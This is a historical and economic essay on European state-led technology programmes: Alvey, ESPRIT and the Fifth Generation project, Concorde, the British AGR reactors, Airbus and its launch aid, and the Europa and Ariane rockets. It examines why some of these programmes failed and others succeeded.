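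Alvey's evaluators studied the programme while it was running, an approach that Guy and Georghiou (1989) call real-time evaluation. It lets participants describe their aims before they know the results, but it can miss effects on sales, which may take many years to appear. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, who directed the programme from 1983 to 1987, credits it with better collaboration between universities and industry and with a pool of highly skilled people. But he concedes that its overall impact seemed "less than optimal", and argues that paying for research is not enough to build a high-technology industry. His admission is more convincing because, as a former director, he had every reason to defend the programme.

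Neither programme restored Europe's position in computers, but this doesn't show that the research was poor. The Economist cited an estimate that the world's information industry was worth nearly $300 billion a year. ESPRIT's annual budget, including industry's half, was less than a thousandth of that.

### How the Fifth Generation ended

Japanese researchers first showed their fifth-generation computer in the United States in October 1989. It did not talk, and the project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had originally expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). They now described their main goal as parallel processing and the programming for it. The original plan had been for 1,000 processors, but the machine on display had 16 and the largest in Japan had 64. American computer scientists who saw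 the machine were nevertheless impressed, and said the Japanese had shared all their results openly.

The final machines were much larger, with up to 512 processors. In March 1993, ICOT declared the project a success and called its prototype the world's fastest computer for processing knowledge, though few others were trying to build such a machine. Programmers often find it hard to keep hundreds of processors usefully busy, so a better sign of technical success is that one of ICOT's programs, which proved mathematical theorems, ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one.

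But Japan's computer makers had little use for the technology. The New York Times reported in June 1992, in an article that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that the industry had moved in a different direction during the project's ten years. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. One benefit, according to the newspaper, was the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Ishikawa says the project employed about 100 people, so the larger figure may include those who did related research in companies.

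Strategic Computing missed its main goal too. Roland and Shiman put its cost at $1 billion over ten years and conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled both a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots, then quietly turned the programme towards faster computers for scientific calculation. But speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and the navy received two useful planning systems. Supporters said that another program, which planned the loading of military supplies, repaid everything the initiative had spent on AI through its use in the 1991 Gulf War, though this claim would be very hard to check.

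### Was there a Japanese lead?

Japan was not ahead in AI. Its Fifth Generation project was a plan to take the lead, and the officials who ran Strategic Computing, the American response, thought Japan was behind. The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the 1980s, but Strategic Computing was only partly responsible. Even some of the program's supporters thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong approach before the United States responded.

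However, Japan was strong in memory chips and Europe was weak in electronics. Europeans who supported ESPRIT for that reason were responding to a real gap, even if talk of thinking machines had helped create the political mood. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes the episode as a global arms race in AI. That description fits the American debate better than it fits ESPRIT, which covered much more than AI.

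Defenders of the programmes can fairly reply that they were useful whether or not Japan was ahead. They trained people, and they taught companies that had failed to cooperate in the 1970s to do research together. The strongest evidence for this is that the Community continued ESPRIT into the 1990s, when the Fifth Generation was plainly no longer a threat. The funding may also have continued because companies and laboratories that receive public money every year rarely ask a government to stop. But a government that cared only about beating Japan would have had little reason to keep paying.

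## Why did Britain and France build Concorde, and why did they not stop?

Britain and France tried to skip a generation in civil aviation, whereas European computer makers tried to match machines that IBM already sold. The American companies Boeing and Douglas had come to dominate the market for jet airliners, all of which flew slower than sound. Concorde would carry about 100 passengers across the Atlantic at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. The two governments agreed to build it in November 1962. British ministers tried to withdraw within two years and later reviewed the project many times, but it continued. Concorde entered service in 1976, when its only buyers were the two countries' state airlines.

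### Skipping a generation

In 1956 the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, formed a committee with the British aircraft industry to study supersonic airliners. Nick Gardner, who later estimated the costs of the Concorde programme, recalled that the committee consisted of engineers, with no economists (Owen, 2002). In 1959 the committee recommended a long-range airliner. It expected development to cost £75 million to £95 million and airlines to buy 150 to 500 aircraft.

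Sir Philip Jones, who ran the project for the British government in the early 1970s, found a simple argument in the early papers: the Americans dominated the market, a new slender wing made long-distance supersonic flight possible, and passengers would always pay for speed. The engineers were right about the wing. But the planners assumed that Concorde could charge about 20 per cent more than existing jets. By the time it entered service, it competed with wide-bodied aircraft such as the Boeing 747, which carried each passenger much more cheaply. A country trying to overtake a leader has to beat what the leader will be selling when the new product is ready.

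Aubrey Jones, the minister who received the committee's report, suggested a joint aircraft to the French in June 1959. He was tired of seeing the Treasury cancel aircraft projects and thought a joint one would be harder to cancel. He also believed Britain had been wrong to stay out of the European Economic Community, and hoped that working with France would partly make up for it.

The government then tried to find an American partner. In July 1960 the Cabinet paid for more design work, mainly to strengthen its position in talks with Washington. But the Americans preferred a steel aircraft that would fly at about Mach 3, and they wanted to build it themselves. Britain was evidently willing to share the supersonic market with the country it feared.

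### A treaty without an exit

Treasury officials opposed the project from the start. They expected costs to rise and doubted that the aircraft could compete with slower jets, according to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), a study based on British government records. A Cabinet committee under R. A. Butler could not decide. In his report of November 1962, Butler warned that American industry might produce something better, but also that staying out could mean leaving the large airliner business altogether. He expected sales of "substantially less than 170". Less than three weeks later, the aviation minister, Julian Amery, told the Cabinet that at least 150 to 170 could be sold.

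Neither the manufacturers nor the state airline BOAC would risk their own money. Sir Peter Baldwin, who worked in the Cabinet secretariat, recalled that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled the matter by saying he would not let de Gaulle do it alone.

The treaty of 29 November 1962 split the work, costs and sales proceeds equally. A draft in July had covered only further studies, for which the Treasury allowed £50,000, but the final text committed both countries to designing and producing an aircraft. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1973) that the treaty contained no break clause, which would have let a partner leave under stated conditions.

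The British deliberately left a cancellation clause out of the treaty, though accounts of their reasons differ. Peter Thorneycroft, who had done most of the negotiating, told an official that Britain could not start something so big with the French by assuming it would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British expected the French to back out. Sakade, in *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, adds that a formal treaty, registered with the United Nations, offered some protection against American pressure. Whatever the reason, the omission helped lock Britain into the project. Britain may also have hoped to win de Gaulle's support for its entry to the EEC, but he vetoed its application in January 1963.

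### Labour tries to leave

Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 and announced ten days later that it wanted to re-examine Concorde, though it actually wanted to cancel the project. The aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, had learned of the plan only the day before the Cabinet discussed it, and he had to explain it in Paris. His most senior official called the government's approach "a text book example of how not to do it".

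The French stayed calm and kept open the possibility of suing at the International Court in The Hague. The British government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200 million. Denza, who researched the question, explained that Britain would have to compensate France for its losses. If France carried on alone, it would get all the credit while Britain still paid half the cost.

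Staying in was defensible on the figures available at the time. An American estimate from November 1964 put Britain's share of development at $400 million, or about £143 million. Paying £200 million to withdraw made sense only if ministers expected costs to rise sharply. Ministers also planned to cancel a military jet, the TSR-2, and Jenkins warned that its maker, the British Aircraft Corporation, could not survive losing both projects. In January 1965 the government announced that it would honour the treaty.

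Jenkins later heard, but could not confirm, that the French had been about to give up. He thought a quiet approach would almost certainly have allowed both countries to cancel. But Handel Davies, a British official who knew his French counterparts well, was sure the French had meant to go to court. *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), on a British government history blog, even claims that France cut off all diplomatic communication. This is hard to reconcile with Jenkins's meetings in France and the three formal notes he says the French sent.

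### The later reviews

Philip Jones recalled that ministers considered cancellation every three to six months for the next decade. In March 1969 the attorney general put the chance of "unacceptable costs" from a French lawsuit at fifty-fifty. Tony Benn, the technology minister, reminded his colleagues that Concorde employed 16,000 people, half of them in Bristol, where he had his parliamentary seat. The Cabinet postponed a decision and slowed the funding. Another minister, Barbara Castle, wrote in her diary that most of her colleagues thought it politically impossible to cancel Concorde before the next election but wanted to cancel it immediately after that election, which they lost in June 1970.

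The incoming Conservatives under Edward Heath had the best opportunity to stop. Benn's former officials told the new technology minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that cancellation would save about £150 million. Officials responsible for the airlines also wanted to cancel, and the Foreign Office thought withdrawal would have little effect on talks on joining the EEC. But in his paper for the Cabinet, Rippon stressed French goodwill and export earnings and omitted much of the evidence against the project. Kelsey concludes that by then ministers were misleading the Cabinet, rather than officials misleading ministers.

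The legal argument for continuing was much weaker in 1970 than in 1964. The attorney general now estimated possible damages at between £40 million and £230 million. If we take the midpoint, £135 million, and the previous year's even odds of having to pay, the expected bill was about £68 million, less than half of what cancelling would save. A cautious minister might still have feared the worst case. Heath decided to wait for flight tests, and in December his Cabinet cancelled the BAC 3-11, a British wide-bodied airliner, partly because it could not afford both aircraft. Many officials thought slower, larger aircraft like the BAC 3-11 were the industry's future.

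In November 1971 Lord Rothschild, who headed a new unit of policy advisers, told the Cabinet that Concorde was "a commercial disaster" and should never have been started. His unit still recommended continuing for political reasons. Britain was negotiating to enter the EEC, and the government had just rescued Rolls-Royce, which made Concorde's engines. In December Heath promised the French his full support.

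Britain joined the EEC in January 1973, so it no longer needed Concorde to help it get in. That same month Pan American, the most important potential foreign customer, decided not to buy. The manufacturers admitted that they might sell only about 40 aircraft of the existing design and asked for another £150 million to improve it. Michael Heseltine, the minister responsible for aerospace, wanted to scrap Concorde and described building only 16 as a "masked cancellation", according to Kelsey's *History Suggests Treasury Control is Sometimes for the Best*.

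Wilson returned to power in 1974 and found most of his Cabinet leaning towards cancellation. The chancellor, Denis Healey, argued that finishing the aircraft would bring further losses on production, sales and operation. An official study found that cancellation would hardly affect the rest of the aircraft industry. But Benn fought for Concorde, and the French refused to give it up because they worried about jobs in Toulouse and about appearing to yield to the Americans. The French wanted to build three more, but in July Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to complete only the 16 aircraft already in hand.

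### Costs, sales and service

The table compares early expectations with the outcome. The costs cover both countries. The conversion to 1975 prices uses the British retail price index and is approximate. The 1964 figure is double the American estimate of Britain's share, and the last row is based on the assumption that spending was centred on 1970.

| Date | Development cost at the time | In 1975 prices | Expected sales |
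|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | £75–95 million | £210–265 million | 150–500 |
| 1962 | £150–170 million | £380–430 million | At least 150–170 |
| 1964 | About £285 million | About £690 million | |
| Later 1960s | | | At most 50 (British view), 150–200 (French view) |
| 1973 | | | About 40 |
| Outcome | About £1,100 million | About £2,000 million | 14, all to the two state airlines |

Inflation explains only part of the increase. Even after adjusting for it, development cost about five times what the Cabinet had expected in 1962. Including other public spending, the two countries paid more than £1,700 million before adjusting for inflation, and Britain's share was about £880 million.

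The design left very little margin for error. At take-off, fuel made up half of Concorde's weight and the payload only 6 per cent. Gardner described how the aircraft became heavier and needed larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing, so the engineers added a bulge. The bulge increased air resistance, which required more fuel, a heavier structure to carry it, and larger wheels again. The engineers had to redesign the aircraft at least twice.

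This growth was predictable. In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked for the British manufacturer, compared Concorde with earlier projects and predicted its final weight to within about 1 per cent. His managing director at first told him to tear up the paper.

Scheduled flights began in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. Services to New York did not start until November 1977 because the airport's owners banned the aircraft over noise, and the airlines had to defeat the ban in court. The hoped-for worldwide network never developed. In 1979 the British government wrote off what British Airways had paid for its aircraft, in return for 80 per cent of any future surplus, but no surplus appeared. The airline bought its way out of the arrangement in 1984 and took over the support costs. It later made an operating profit at premium fares, partly because it no longer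 had to recover the purchase price. Owen counts more than two million passengers by the late 1990s. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, three years after a fatal crash near Paris.

### Two British errors

In 1977 David Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, accused the British state of "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". He meant Concorde and the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), a British design for nuclear power stations. According to Kelsey, Henderson estimated their combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a series of blog posts, gives his upper estimate for the reactors as £2.1 billion. If the total includes that figure, the remaining £2.3 billion is for Concorde.

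Henderson used cost-benefit analysis, which compares the resources a project uses with the value of what it produces, measuring both against what would have happened without the project. Such analyses normally include interest on money tied up for years. At 10 per cent a year, £100 million spent in 1965 counts as about £259 million in 1975. Interest may explain why the implied loss on Concorde is larger than Britain's total public spending on it, roughly £1.6 billion in 1975 prices.

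A 1971 British study surveyed the firms involved in Concorde and found that most had done fairly ordinary work for the project. This weakens an objection that Concorde's supporters could raise, that the calculation misses technology that suppliers learned to use elsewhere. Those benefits were too poorly documented to justify large programmes. Henderson's result for the reactors is easier to dispute because it depends on what their American competitors would have cost.

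### The gas-cooled reactors

The state Atomic Energy Authority had developed the AGR from Britain's first nuclear power stations. In 1965 the state electricity company compared it with American designs for a new station, Dungeness B, and chose the AGR. The minister of power told Parliament, "We have hit the jackpot this time." *Going Critical* (Patterson 1985), a hostile history of British nuclear power, shows that the AGR's advantage depended almost entirely on one assumption about refuelling. The comparison put the cost of electricity at 0.457 old pence per unit from the AGR and 0.489 from the best American reactor, a difference of about 7 per cent. But the American figure included a penalty of about 6.5 per cent because that reactor had to shut down to refuel, while the AGR was supposed to refuel at full power. Without the penalty, electricity from the American reactor would have cost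 about 0.459 pence, almost the same as from the AGR. By 1985 no commercial AGR had managed to refuel its whole core at full power.

The only working AGR produced about 30 megawatts, and each reactor at Dungeness B was to produce about twenty times as much. The station was due to open in 1970 but did not start up until the end of 1982. Its inflation-adjusted cost had more than doubled, and no foreign country ever bought an AGR.

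Henderson blamed state engineers who monopolised advice to ministers, and a civil service culture that kept doubts inside departments. Kelsey partly agrees. The Treasury's chief economic adviser suspected that the assessment was biased towards the AGR, but his colleagues thought they lacked the expertise to challenge it. The electricity company refused to give the Ministry of Power's scientists the figures they needed. Officials in that ministry worried that the design of the reactor's pressure vessel was unfinished, but the Treasury never heard about their concerns. Technical officials had great influence over Concorde too. The two most senior people in charge of it in the late 1960s had spent much of their careers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, and they kept supporting it after others in their ministry wanted to cancel it.

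Kelsey rejects the idea that the engineers had a monopoly on advice. Sceptics spoke up, especially about Concorde, but ministers overruled them because the ministers believed Britain's industrial future was at stake. James Callaghan, as chancellor, refused to reopen the reactor decision because he feared damaging exports. Kelsey also disputes Henderson's claim that the government learned nothing. In the 1970s it cut Concorde and the reactor programme far below their original ambitions, with help from Rothschild's unit, which did not answer to any one department.

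According to the second Soft Machines post, the engineers had better reasons than Henderson acknowledged. Britain had years of experience with gas-cooled reactors, and its fuel plants and trained staff would have been less useful for an American design. Some British experts also doubted the safety of American reactors, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave those doubts more weight.

Later costs also weaken Henderson's estimate. He assumed that American-type reactors would cost £132 per kilowatt in 1973 prices. On that basis, Sizewell B, the only one Britain later built, should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion. In 1980 the government expected Torness, a late AGR station, to cost £1.1 billion in that year's prices, which is not very different from Sizewell B's cost after inflation. Both stations took eight years to build.

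However, the cost of a single reactor built after a long public inquiry is a poor guide to what a whole series like France's American-licensed stations would have cost. The AGRs proved more useful than Henderson expected, and some were still supplying low-carbon electricity in the 2020s. This makes the loss look smaller but does not justify the reasoning behind Dungeness B.

### The American programme that stopped

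Concorde worried American officials too. In November 1962 Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), warned President Kennedy that a successful Concorde would eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes how Kennedy then kept asking about French and British progress. He announced an American supersonic airliner on 5 June 1963, a day after Pan American ordered six Concordes.

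By 1967, 16 airlines had reserved 74 Concordes because none wanted to be without one if its competitors had them. Pan American wanted a larger, faster American aircraft, and its president later called the Concorde orders "a sort of an insurance program". The reservations did not oblige the airlines to buy, and the head of the British manufacturer called them "phoney orders". The FAA nevertheless cited them as evidence that Concorde was a serious rival. Reservations made out of fear thus looked like demand and helped to keep governments in the race.

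Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, led the committee overseeing the American programme. He thought the United States would build a better aircraft and should not let Concorde determine its schedule. Horwitch concludes that the foreign threat helped the programme survive its critics but never sped it up. Some participants on the European side told Owen that wanting to stay ahead of the Americans had led to hasty decisions.

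In March 1971 Congress stopped funding the American supersonic aircraft, whose critics objected to its noise, its possible effect on the ozone layer and its doubtful economics. Concorde's only remaining competitor was the Soviet Tu-144, which Western officials did not consider a commercial threat. If Concorde had still been mainly a race against the United States, Britain and France could have slowed down or stopped. Instead, Heath recommitted Britain nine months later. Fear of American dominance explains why the two countries chose a supersonic aircraft and why the British Cabinet overruled the Treasury in 1962. It explains much less of what Britain did after 1970, although the French still saw Concorde as proof of their independence.

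The treaty best explains why Labour backed down in 1965, when leaving looked more expensive than staying. Its legal force mattered less in 1970, but it still gave France a say over Concorde that no foreign government had over the American programme. Sakade argues that continuing cost Britain more than compensating France would have. Other historians have concluded the opposite, and nobody can know what a court would have awarded.

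But a government can persist with a project without a treaty. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for years, partly to keep its nuclear construction industry alive, though no foreign partner could have sued it for stopping. Jobs mattered at least as much for Concorde. A crowd of Bristol aircraft workers once handed Benn a note reminding him that his job depended on them, as theirs did on him.

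Money already spent influenced people, although it should not have, since cancellation could not recover it. As early as 1964, the aviation ministry's top official told the Treasury that Concorde should have been stopped before so much had been committed to it, although most of the spending was still to come. By 1974 much of the work on the 16 aircraft was done, which made finishing them look cheaper than it was. The American programme had never flown a prototype, so Congress had less to abandon. The United States had also just landed people on the moon, and Kelsey thinks this made it easier for Americans to give up a supersonic airliner without feeling second-rate.

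## Why did Airbus and Ariane succeed?

In September 1967, while Britain and France were building Concorde, they agreed with West Germany to develop the A300, an airliner for short and medium routes that would fly no faster than existing jets. Its maker, Airbus, now sells more airliners than Boeing. Europe's first joint rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit, but its successor, Ariane, led the commercial launch market for much of the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s.

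Europe really was behind in airliners. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated in 1972 that the United States supplied about 80 per cent of the world market for civil aircraft and Europe 16 per cent.

### An aircraft the Americans had not built

Around 1970, American companies introduced the four-engined Boeing 747 and the three-engined McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and Lockheed TriStar, all wide-bodied airliners, which have two aisles. None was designed mainly for short, busy routes, where airlines flew smaller jets such as the Boeing 727. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman 1988) explains that the twin-engined Airbus A300 was smaller than the American wide-bodies and cheaper to run than the narrow-bodied jets. Boeing did not deliver a close competitor, the 767, until 1982, eight years after Airbus delivered the first A300.

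The original plan was for a 300-seat aircraft with a new Rolls-Royce engine. American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, reports in *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* that the partners expected to spend $532 million. Britain and France were each to pay 37.5 per cent and West Germany 25 per cent. In late 1968 the manufacturers, worried that the aircraft was too big for the market, cut it to about 250 seats. The smaller aircraft could use an engine that General Electric was already making for American airliners.

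Britain withdrew from the Airbus project in April 1969, after losing the engine work, and France and West Germany split the cost equally. The British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings and invested £35 million of its own money. France had wanted independence from American technology, but the new airliner depended on American engines. CII, the French computer champion, had made a similar compromise when it bought American chips.

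Airlines dealt with one company, Airbus Industrie, which the partners set up in 1970. Gellman Research Associates' *An Economic and Financial Review of Airbus Industrie* (1990), a study for the US Commerce Department, describes how it worked. The manufacturers owned Airbus Industrie and were also its main subcontractors. They agreed in advance on each piece of work's share of an aircraft's cost, and Airbus Industrie paid them accordingly. It handled marketing and set prices, while a committee of government officials approved new models. The arrangement made it almost impossible to tell whether an aircraft was profitable, and some owners complained that Airbus Industrie cut prices too far to win sales.

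### Finding customers

Airbus had sold only 34 aircraft by September 1976, more than half of them to French and West German airlines. President Gerald Ford asked his staff whether Airbus threatened American manufacturers. His adviser Cannon (1976), in *Meeting on Aircraft Noise*, replied that the best analysts did not consider it a serious threat. An attached memorandum estimated that governments had invested at least $1 billion in Airbus, about 85 per cent of the total. It called the A300 the most competitive foreign airliner ever built in technical terms, and blamed its poor sales on airlines' bad experiences with earlier European aircraft and their doubts about getting parts and repairs.

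Sales then almost stopped until 1977. According to a study published by the US National Academies, no American company could have survived with only ten orders in its first five years, as Airbus did.

Airbus's breakthrough was a deal with Eastern Air Lines, which *No Sir, It's an American Aircraft* reconstructs from company and government archives. In 1977 Airbus lent Eastern four A300s and three spare engines for six months, for one dollar. France and West Germany guaranteed the money. Airbus made about 200 changes to the aircraft at Eastern's request, which was normal for American manufacturers but not for European ones. Suppliers kept representatives and spare parts in the United States. Airbus also kept the talks quiet, partly to avoid association with Concorde, whose operators were then fighting in court for the right to land in New York.

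In 1978 Eastern ordered 23 aircraft. Boeing complained to Congress about subsidies, but Eastern's president, Frank Borman, could answer that a third of the aircraft's value was American. Airbus had lost its British partner over the American engines, but they helped protect its most important sale.

Deliveries of the A300 rose from 15 in 1978 to 46 in 1982. Delivery figures in Baldwin and Krugman's paper imply that Airbus supplied about 9 per cent of the large jets delivered outside the Soviet bloc in 1980 and 18 per cent in 1984, by which time it had a second model. But Airbus lost about $1 billion on sales of $9.3 billion between 1980 and 1984, according to Gellman Research Associates.

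The A320, a smaller aircraft that entered service in 1988, became the best-selling airliner in history. Airbus had built almost 13,000 aircraft of the A320 family by October 2026. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. In 2024 it delivered 766 and had orders for over 8,600 more. In 2025 it delivered 793 and Boeing delivered 600, though Boeing's troubles with the 737 MAX account for part of that lead. Airbus made a net profit of almost €5 billion that year.

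### Launch aid

Governments paid for most of the early development through launch aid, loans that a manufacturer repays as it sells aircraft. For the A320, the British government lent British Aerospace about £250 million. A minister explained in Hansard (1986) that the company would repay £50 million on fixed dates and the rest through a levy on each aircraft sold. If the A320 had failed, taxpayers would have lost most of the money.

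By February 1997 the government had received £250.2 million, slightly more than it had lent, according to Hansard (1997). Aviation Strategy, a trade journal, put the total at £334.6 million two years later. That total and the yearly payments listed in another answer in Hansard (1997) imply a return of between 3 and 4 per cent a year, less than inflation. But the levy was still bringing in money in 2001, when a minister called the loan "a good investment for the British taxpayer" (Hansard (2001)).

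Other British loans did worse. The government had lent £38.4 million for the Westland W-30 helicopter and recovered nothing. It had also lent £447 million for the larger Airbus A330 and A340 and recovered only £7 million by 1999, though most of those repayments were not yet due.

Gellman Research Associates estimated that France, West Germany and Britain had spent $8.2 billion supporting Airbus by 1990. They concluded that no Airbus programme would earn the 8.7 per cent a year that European companies then paid to borrow, so no private firm would have invested. They were working for the American government, which had an interest in this answer, and their forecasts stopped at 2008. But the A320's later success changes the financial result less than one might expect, because at 8.7 per cent a year, $100 earned in 2025 was worth only about $3 in 1983, when the A320 programme began.

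### Did the subsidy pay?

A subsidy can lose money and still be worthwhile if it makes aircraft cheaper for everyone. Baldwin and Krugman tested this with a model in which the A300 and the Boeing 767 compete until 1998. Each aircraft costs $1.5 billion to develop, and each doubling of a company's output cuts its production cost by about 13 per cent. To match actual prices and market shares in 1984, they had to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17 per cent higher than Boeing's at the same output.

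With Airbus removed from the model, Boeing had the market to itself from 1982 and charged nearly 40 per cent more. The table compares the two cases, in billions of 1974 dollars, with future gains and losses discounted at 5 per cent a year.

| Region | Gain to airlines and passengers | Cost to taxpayers or Boeing | Net effect of Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 (subsidy) | −0.04 |
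| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 (Boeing's lost profits) | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | none | 1.81 |

European taxpayers lost about as much as European airlines and passengers gained. Countries without an aircraft industry gained most, because they got cheaper aircraft without paying for the subsidies. The three rows add up to a net loss to the world of about $1.2 billion.

The United States loses in every version of the estimate, but Europe could easily gain or lose. Europe gains about $0.6 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent and loses about $0.9 billion at 10 per cent. The European result also depends on how strongly airlines react to prices, which Baldwin and Krugman had to estimate indirectly. If airlines react weakly, the subsidy costs only $0.3 billion and European customers gain almost $2 billion.

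In comments published with the paper, the economist Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have entered this market if Airbus had not, in which case Boeing would have had no monopoly. Another economist, Richard Harris, objected that the model treats Boeing as unsubsidised despite its military contracts. The model's most important omission may be the A300's contribution to later aircraft, since the A320 would probably not have existed without it.

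In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit subsidies to aircraft makers. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, found that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after the agreement, which suggests that airlines had been receiving part of the subsidy through lower prices.

### The case before the WTO

The agreement did not last. In 2004 the United States and the European Union took each other to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. According to Flight International, the United States said that $15 billion of launch aid had saved Airbus more than $100 billion in borrowing costs. The Europeans replied that since 1992 Airbus had repaid 40 per cent more than it had received, and they accused Boeing of benefiting from $23.7 billion in illegal subsidies. The repayment figure probably makes Airbus's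 record look better than it was, because it would count repayments of loans made before 1992 but not the loans themselves.

The WTO ruled against both Europe and the United States. It found that European subsidies had caused Boeing to lose sales, and in October 2019 it allowed the United States to retaliate against up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year, according to the International Trade Compliance Update. A year later it allowed the EU to retaliate against almost $4 billion of American trade a year because of subsidies to Boeing (Raja, 2020, *EU can seek $4 billion in retaliation in Boeing dispute, says WTO*). In June 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years.

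These rulings don't show that subsidies decided who won the market. Neven and Sykes (2014) point out that airlines negotiate each purchase separately. If Boeing could already offer the lowest price on a deal, a subsidy to Boeing would only have increased its profit, and Airbus would have lost the sale anyway.

### Europa's divided command

In 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a missile it had spent heavily on, and looked for partners to help turn it into a satellite launcher. This led to the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), formed in 1962, and its rocket, Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy built the test satellites, and Belgium and the Netherlands provided ground equipment. Each government placed contracts with its own companies, and ELDO's staff had little power over them.

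Britain's Blue Streak stage worked in four of its five solo tests, but all six flights that combined it with other stages failed. In November 1968 the German third stage exploded, and in July 1969 its engine did not start. In June 1970 the third stage worked, but the protective nose cone failed to come off, which left Europa too heavy to reach orbit. A larger version, Europa II, broke up in November 1971.

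A rocket fails if any one of its main parts fails, so a rocket with four parts that each work 80 per cent of the time works only 41 per cent of the time. Someone therefore has to be able to make one country's engineers change their design to suit another's, and nobody at ELDO could. Management was only part of the problem, since many early American rockets failed too. But the American programmes found and corrected their faults more quickly, partly because they launched much more often.

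### American conditions and a French-led rocket

France and West Germany had planned to use Europa II to launch Symphonie, their experimental communications satellite. They had to turn to the United States, which agreed to launch the satellite only if they did not use it commercially. Washington wanted to protect Intelsat, the international satellite network it had helped create and in which it had the largest share. NASA launched the two Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975.

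This was not a general refusal. In 1972 President Richard Nixon had promised to launch other countries' satellites for peaceful purposes, though communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat faced extra conditions. But a country that wanted to sell satellite services could hardly rely on a launch supplier with an interest in a competing network. The fear of dependence rested on an actual case, as it did with the Caravelle airliners that France could not sell to China.

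European governments agreed to build Ariane in 1973. France paid more than 60 per cent of the cost and accepted responsibility for large overruns. Its space agency, CNES, managed the project. In return, other governments led the projects they cared about most. West Germany led Spacelab, a laboratory carried by the American space shuttle, and Britain led a maritime communications satellite project. The European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced ELDO in 1975, supervised all three.

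Ariane's designers used the same type of engine, the Viking, in both lower stages, and used the more difficult hydrogen technology only in the small third stage. Ariane 1 could lift 1,850 kilograms towards the high orbit that communications satellites use, about five times as much as Europa II. Its first flight, on 24 December 1979, was successful. The second failed, but nine of its eleven launches succeeded.

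In 1980 CNES and the manufacturers founded Arianespace, the first company to sell launches commercially. Its Ariane 4 rocket succeeded in 113 of 116 launches between 1988 and 2003 and carried about half of the world's commercial satellites. The launch site in French Guiana also helped, because the Earth's rotation gives rockets a bigger boost near the equator.

Arianespace also benefited from an American mistake. The United States had decided to launch almost everything on the space shuttle and was phasing out its single-use rockets. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, President Ronald Reagan barred the shuttle from carrying most commercial satellites, and for a few years Arianespace had little competition.

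### Losing the lead to SpaceX

The American company SpaceX began launching commercial communications satellites into high orbits in 2013, at much lower prices than Arianespace's. It landed the first stage of an orbital rocket in 2015 and reused one in 2017. By about then it had overtaken Arianespace in the commercial market. Public money helped SpaceX too, since NASA had paid it to develop a cargo service for the International Space Station and then bought the flights.

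In 2014 European governments chose to develop Ariane 6, which was meant to be cheaper than Ariane 5, but each rocket could fly only once. ESA still gave each country contracts roughly in proportion to its contribution, which kept governments paying but spread the work over many factories. Reuse made less sense for a rocket that flew only a few times a year, because the factories would have had too little to do.

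Ariane has kept more of its political value than its commercial value. It still lets European governments launch military satellites without asking anyone's permission. But Ariane 5 retired in July 2023, a year before Ariane 6 first flew, and in 2024 the EU had to pay SpaceX to launch four satellites for Galileo, its navigation system. By then, European governments had agreed to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year. Ariane 6 flew four times in 2025, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew more than 160 times, mostly with SpaceX's own satellites.

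### Successes and failures compared

| Programme | Customers | Control | Technical ambition | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A300 | Airlines with busy short routes | One company coordinated work and sales | Moderate, with an existing engine | Britain left and the others continued |
| Ariane | European governments, then satellite operators | CNES | Moderate, except for the third stage | Other governments could limit their share |
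| Europa | Almost none outside the partner governments | Divided among governments | High for countries new to large rockets | Governments cancelled it after a decade |
| Concorde | Two state airlines | Two equal partners | Very high | No break clause |
| Unidata | Companies that mostly preferred IBM | Committees | High, a full range to compete with IBM | France left and the partnership collapsed |

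Airbus and Ariane both had customers who saved money or gained something else by buying, and both had someone in charge. Neither programme raced to match a rival's newest product, and Airbus did best where its competitors had left gaps in the market.

With five programmes and four conditions, though, a pattern can easily appear by chance. The Mercure, a French airliner of the 1970s, met most of the same conditions. Dassault controlled the design, the engines were American, the technology was fairly conventional, and the French government lent much of the money against future sales. But the plane could not fly far enough for most airlines, and Dassault delivered only ten, all to the French domestic airline Air Inter.

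Politicians who call for an "Airbus of AI" rarely mention the Mercure or the A380, a double-deck airliner for more than 500 passengers. Airbus misjudged the market for the A380 even though it had launch aid, experienced managers and orders from several large airlines. Before the A380 flew, Irwin and Pavcnik predicted that it would take more sales from Airbus's own wide-bodied aircraft than from the Boeing 747. Airbus stopped making it in 2021 after 251 aircraft.

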